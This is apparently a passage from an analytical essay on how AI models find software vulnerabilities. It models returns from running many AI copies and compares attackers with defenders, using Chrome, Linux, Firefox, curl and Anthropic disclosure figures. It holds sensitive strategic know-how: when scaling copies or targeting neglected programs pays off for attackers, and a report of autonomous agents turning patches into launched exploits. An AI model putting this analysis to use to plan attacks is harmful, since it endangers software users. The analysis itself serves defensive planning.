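If the old bugs do run out, discoveries should fall to about the rate at which developers add new ones, as they did in OSS-Fuzz. Chrome gives a rough idea of that rate. Google's agents also check each day's code changes, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. That is a small fraction of what the scans of existing code were finding, so those scans were mostly finding old bugs. The actual rate of new vulnerabilities must be higher than 20 a month, since the daily checks surely miss some.

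Another test is the age of newly reported bugs. If old bugs are running out, a growing share of reports should come from recent code. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this yet. In the public records for 2026, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used software were several times more common than before, and total disclosures more than doubled. They consider the question of depletion still open.

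### The disagreement at Black Hat

Both views came up around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In a keynote, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described searching the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities with students. Older GPT models found around 300, fewer than the 479 a newspaper had credited to Mythos. The team attributed the difference to the workflow around the model and built similar workflows for three GPT models, raising the count to around 600. It then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and reached about 1,000.

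The team found bugs faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes, so kernel developers had probably not confirmed many of them. But the count more than tripled without a new generation of models. On this evidence, the kernel is far from running out of bugs that AI can find, and improving the search method still uncovers more of them.

In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, a report on the keynote, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET makes the hopeful case. People could never have checked thirty years of accumulated software, but AI might manage to check all of it. After that, only better models would find new bugs in old code, and developers would use the same models to remove bugs from new code before release. Discoveries would peak and then decline. Anscombe acknowledges that this may be "misplaced optimism".

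The kernel figures are consistent with this forecast, since each increase came from a change of method and Anscombe expects better methods to keep finding bugs. But they call into question how soon the decline would arrive. If improvements as large as the Arizona team's keep coming every few months, each will expose a new set of bugs before developers have finished fixing the last. The decline depends on developers fixing bugs faster than improved methods expose them, and there is little sign of that in 2026.

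Developers can also eliminate bugs without finding each one. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in its privileged process. Mozilla locked the objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. Logs from its AI searches later showed many attempts to escape this way, all of which failed. Running more copies of the same agent would not have helped, because the change had removed the whole class of bugs.

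Google is trying something similar for memory errors in Chrome, where it hopes one new protection will neutralise up to 90% of a common type in part of the graphics code. It expects such protections to also reach diminishing returns within a few years, because they slow the browser down. Its long-term plan is to move code to languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors but not logic errors.

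## What the curves imply for thousands of AI copies seeking exploits

An attacker who can pay for one copy of an AI model can often pay for a thousand, but there is a simple argument that if one copy finds few bugs, the other 999 will add few more. Going from one copy to a thousand takes only about ten doublings. If each doubling finds the same number of new bugs, ten doublings find ten times that number. In Böhme and Falk's simulated program, one machine finds 45 bugs and 1,024 machines find 339, so about a thousand times as many machines find less than eight times as many bugs. In a browser that experts have searched for years, a doubling might find less than one new bug. Defenders can also run the same model first and fix what it finds.

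The argument accurately describes the late part of a search of one program. But its conclusion also depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: all the copies search the same program, the attacker needs many bugs rather than one, and defenders have searched with an equally good method and fixed what they found.

One public result counts against the conclusion. Pesoli and colleagues examined the costs Anthropic published for the campaign in which Claude Mythos Preview found a long-lived bug in OpenBSD. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, there was one finding for every 21 to 42 runs, so a single run would probably have found nothing. The published figures don't show how many of the findings an attacker could use, or how many more a second thousand runs would have produced.

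### Attackers and defenders with the same method

Suppose that defenders have made D attempts to find bugs in a program and fixed every bug they found. An attacker then makes A independent attempts with the same method. A bug with detection rate p is new to the attacker if all the defenders' attempts missed it and at least one of the attacker's hits it. The chance of that is

(1 − p)^D × [1 − (1 − p)^A] = (1 − p)^D − (1 − p)^(D+A)

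Adding this up over all the bugs gives S(D + A) − S(D), which is what both searches would find together minus what the defenders found alone. If every doubling of effort finds k new bugs, the attacker should therefore expect

k × log₂(D + A) − k × log₂(D) = k × log₂(1 + A/D)

The table reuses k = 0.75 from Böhme and Falk's story about Google and k = 31 from their simulated program. The chance of finding at least one bug is calculated assuming that bugs turn up independently.

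| Attacker's effort | New bugs if k = 0.75 | Chance of at least one | New bugs if k = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.4 |
| D | 0.75 | 53% | 31 |
| 100D | 5.0 | 99% | 206 |

Returns diminish sharply only after the attacker has matched the defenders' effort. Until then, the number of bugs found grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. If the defenders have spent 1,000 copy-days on a program, an attacker with one copy expects to find 0.0014k bugs in a day, and an attacker with 1,000 copies expects to find k, almost 700 times as many. A thousand copies therefore find far more than one even in a heavily searched program, but the expected total is still only k, which may be less than one bug.

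The same arithmetic applies to many small attackers. A hundred attackers who each spend D/100 can expect to find k new bugs between them, although each one alone can expect to find almost none. To reduce that total to 0.14k, defenders would have to search ten times as much as all the attackers combined.

The logarithm in the formula is correct only if each doubling finds the same number of new bugs. If that number rises, the defenders' head start is less valuable. The eleven runs of GPT-6 Sol on Windows found 125 bugs that Microsoft had not fixed. If Microsoft fixed them all, another eleven runs would find about 28 more with a straight-line discovery curve, or about 65 with the power law that fits the same data.

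### One program or a thousand

An attacker who will accept a flaw in any of a thousand programs can assign one AI copy to each, and the flaws found in each program add to the total.

How much this helps depends on how thoroughly defenders have already searched. The table applies the formula to one day's work by 1,000 copies, with k = 1 for every program.

| Copy-days defenders have spent on each program | New bugs with all 1,000 copies on one program | New bugs with one copy on each of 1,000 programs |
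|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 138 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Spreading AI copies across many programs helps an attacker mainly when defenders have neglected those programs. It finds a hundred times as many bugs in programs that defenders have barely searched, but almost no more in programs they have searched very heavily.

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay published with Erin Ptacek in March 2026, Thomas Ptacek argues that a shortage of experts has protected most software. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, says experts learned obscure details of font rendering because this helped them break into browsers, which are valuable targets. Few examined printers, routers or hospital databases. He argues that agents end the shortage of expert attention, so attackers no longer need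 to choose targets and can "just aim at everything".

Anthropic's searches are consistent with this. The curl library is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability in it. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had reported in 680 open-source projects by November, or about 7.5 per project. That average leaves out any projects where the models found nothing, and Anthropic may have spent very different amounts on different projects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

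Attackers already favour widely used software that has been tested less. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known in the first half of the year. A third were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports 163 in content management systems and 44 in operating systems.

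Spreading copies across more programs also has diminishing returns. An attacker who starts with the most useful targets will eventually search programs that few people run. Many programs also share libraries, so copies assigned to different programs can still find the same bug.

### When one bug is enough

An attacker targeting one company may need only one usable flaw, so the chance of finding at least one matters more than the number of bugs found.

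Suppose one copy has a 0.05% chance of finding such a flaw in a day. As on the single-bug curve, the chance that at least one copy finds one grows at first almost in proportion to the number of copies. It reaches 4.9% with 100 copies and 39% with 1,000, which is almost 800 times the chance for a single copy. With 10,000 copies it is 99%, so adding more can barely raise it.

A rising cost per bug may also be worth paying. Pesoli and colleagues cite a company that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for previously unknown ways to break into an iPhone. The thousand Mythos runs cost at most $20 each, so $5 million would buy at least 250,000 runs, about eight doublings from a thousand. Even if the last doubling found only one such flaw, selling it could cover the cost of that doubling. This comparison overstates the attacker's return, though, because these buyers want a complete and reliable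 attack, which usually takes more than one bug.

When an attack needs several bugs, its chance of success at first rises faster than the number of copies. Suppose an attack on a browser requires one bug to take over a web page's process and another to escape the sandbox. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding each, and the two finds are independent, its chance of finding both is 0.01%. With ten copies the chance is about 0.9%, or 91 times as high, and with a hundred it is 40%. Layered defences therefore stop small attackers very effectively, but for a large attacker each additional copy at first adds more to the chance of success than the one before.

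### Better models against more copies

A better model can raise the detection rates of bugs that the old model could already find. If every rate rises tenfold but remains small, one copy of the new model is equivalent to ten copies of the old one. Switching models then has the same effect as doubling the number of copies 3.3 times, which adds about 3.3k bugs to a search. An attacker who matches the defenders' effort expects k new bugs if both sides' models have the same detection rates, and 3.5k if the attacker's rates are ten times higher.

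A better model can also find bugs that the defenders' method could never have found. For those bugs, the defenders' effective D is zero no matter how many machines they ran, so the attacker starts at the steep beginning of a new curve. The same is true of a different model of equal quality, to the extent that it finds different bugs.

Telling these effects apart requires a comparison at equal cost, and none exists for Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model. Across 21 major software organisations, disclosures of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. But the project also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. More searching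 could have produced much of the rise, especially in code that nobody had searched seriously with AI before.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget was unclear. Some of the evidence for the earlier models is weak. AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, but Pesoli and colleagues point out that showing a model the right code removes most of the search. A model might recognise a bug whenever it is shown the function, yet rarely find it on its own in a program with thousands of files. The curl result is better evidence because Mythos Preview had to do the search itself, but it covers only one program.

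The review found that Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in other areas. It raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of its findings better, so people could check its reports with less effort. It was also much better at building exploits.

### From a bug to an exploit

If an attacker can turn a share c of new bugs into working exploits, the expected number of exploits is

c × k × log₂(1 + A/D)

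The expected number of exploits therefore grows in proportion to skill at building them, but only logarithmically with the number of copies. For an attacker who has already spent 100 times as much as the defenders, tripling the number of copies raises the expected number of exploits by 24%, while tripling c triples it.

Earlier in 2026, c was low for well-protected software. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox bugs with Claude Opus 4.6. The attempts produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with some protections removed. The later Mythos Preview was a large advance. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

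In the first half of 2026, this ability had not yet led to a matching increase in attacks. VulnCheck traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. Of 126 published vulnerabilities from Anthropic's searches, attackers had exploited one, a critical flaw in the publishing system Ghost.

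The low share means that most published vulnerabilities, whoever finds them, never become known attacks. Even so, half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities can let an attacker run code remotely, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

VulnCheck's wider figures show a similar pattern. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

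These numbers are poor evidence about what attackers' own copies could find. Researchers found and reported the 1,061 vulnerabilities, often giving developers time to fix them, so the 1.3% measures how often attackers use defenders' discoveries. A vulnerability that an attacker found and kept secret would enter the records only after someone noticed the attack, and probably without any sign that AI was involved. Many of the vulnerabilities were also only a few months old, and attackers often take longer than that to exploit one.

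Later figures are more worrying. In August 2026, Google counted 22 exploits of zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers use before a fix exists), compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that both disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. An increase to almost three times the 2025 average is unlikely to be chance. But one month can't establish a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

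### Bugs that defenders find but don't fix

The attacker–defender formula credits defenders with fixing every bug they find. When they don't, an attacker can use the unfixed bugs too.

In Böhme and Falk's simulated program, attackers and defenders with 1,024 machines each would both find 339 bugs, 308 of them the same. If defenders fix every bug they find, attackers can use only the other 31. If defenders leave one in ten unfixed, attackers have 62. If defenders fix only 12%, attackers have about 300.

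The 12% comes from Anthropic's public record of its searches. Coopersmith (2026) preserves the May figures in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. VulnCheck gives the number of candidates at that time, which are possible vulnerabilities that may not have been checked.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
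| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Developers were fixing a larger share of the reports by November, but the number without a known fix had tripled. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many vulnerabilities it can report. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed that 94% were real.

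The real backlog is probably smaller than the recorded one. Some reports were too recent to have been fixed, developers can fix a bug without announcing it, and 3,225 reports went to developers without an outside check, so some of those may be false. Even the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that developers don't intend to fix.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found other problems in an earlier version. Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high-severity or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The summary reported 421 patched findings, but the detailed list showed only 202. The exact share of fixed bugs is therefore uncertain, but attackers would still have plenty to find even if it were much higher.

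Reporting delays add to the risk. Garrity identified 18 bugs that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had probably found at least some of them first. In June, VulnCheck warned that attackers might also find and exploit bugs in the backlog of more than 21,000 unreported candidates.

A patch can help attackers until users install it. Google found an exposed server running several AI agents that compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the process without a human involved. The agents had far less code to search than an agent looking for unknown bugs in a whole program.

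Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch, knowing only roughly what the problem was. A hint like that raises the bug's detection rate, perhaps enormously, so one copy may do what would otherwise take thousands.

### A sharp break or a repair bottleneck

The Ptacek essay predicted that agents would transform exploit development within months, suddenly rather than gradually. This is compatible with diminishing returns, because each method's curve can flatten within one program while a new model starts another curve, or while cheap copies search thousands of programs that experts had ignored.

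Ptacek also reports doubts from other researchers. One expected sandboxes and other layers of protection to keep exploits difficult to write even after bugs became easy to find. Another agreed that agents would produce working exploits for almost everything, but thought they would recombine documented techniques to do it. Many techniques have never been written down, and agents might not rediscover them.

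Pesoli and colleagues expect attackers to gain less. They argue that when bug reports are cheap to produce, the scarce resource becomes the people who must check them, fix the bugs and release the patches. Attackers also have alternatives to finding new vulnerabilities, such as stealing passwords or tricking employees. In Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and with stolen credentials in 22%. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, found that exploitation was the first step in 33% of the cases where it could identify one. Many of those attacks used known flaws that the victims hadn't patched. For many attackers, then, running a thousand copies to search for new bugs would cost much more than breaking in with methods they already have.

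The evidence up to June fits Pesoli and colleagues' view better, because vulnerability disclosures jumped while known exploitation barely grew. Ptacek's forecast looks stronger after August's zero-day count and the automated attacks on newly patched software. The repair bottleneck also makes his forecast more plausible, since attackers can still use every bug that defenders find but can't fix.

Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies relying on open-source software pay to give developers confirmed bug reports with tests and candidate patches instead of raw findings. Results from the simulated program show why this could help more than further searching. With 12% of bugs fixed, doubling the defenders' machines would cut the number of bugs an attacker with 1,024 machines could use from 301 to 299. Fixing 90% of the bugs the defenders had already found would cut it to 62.
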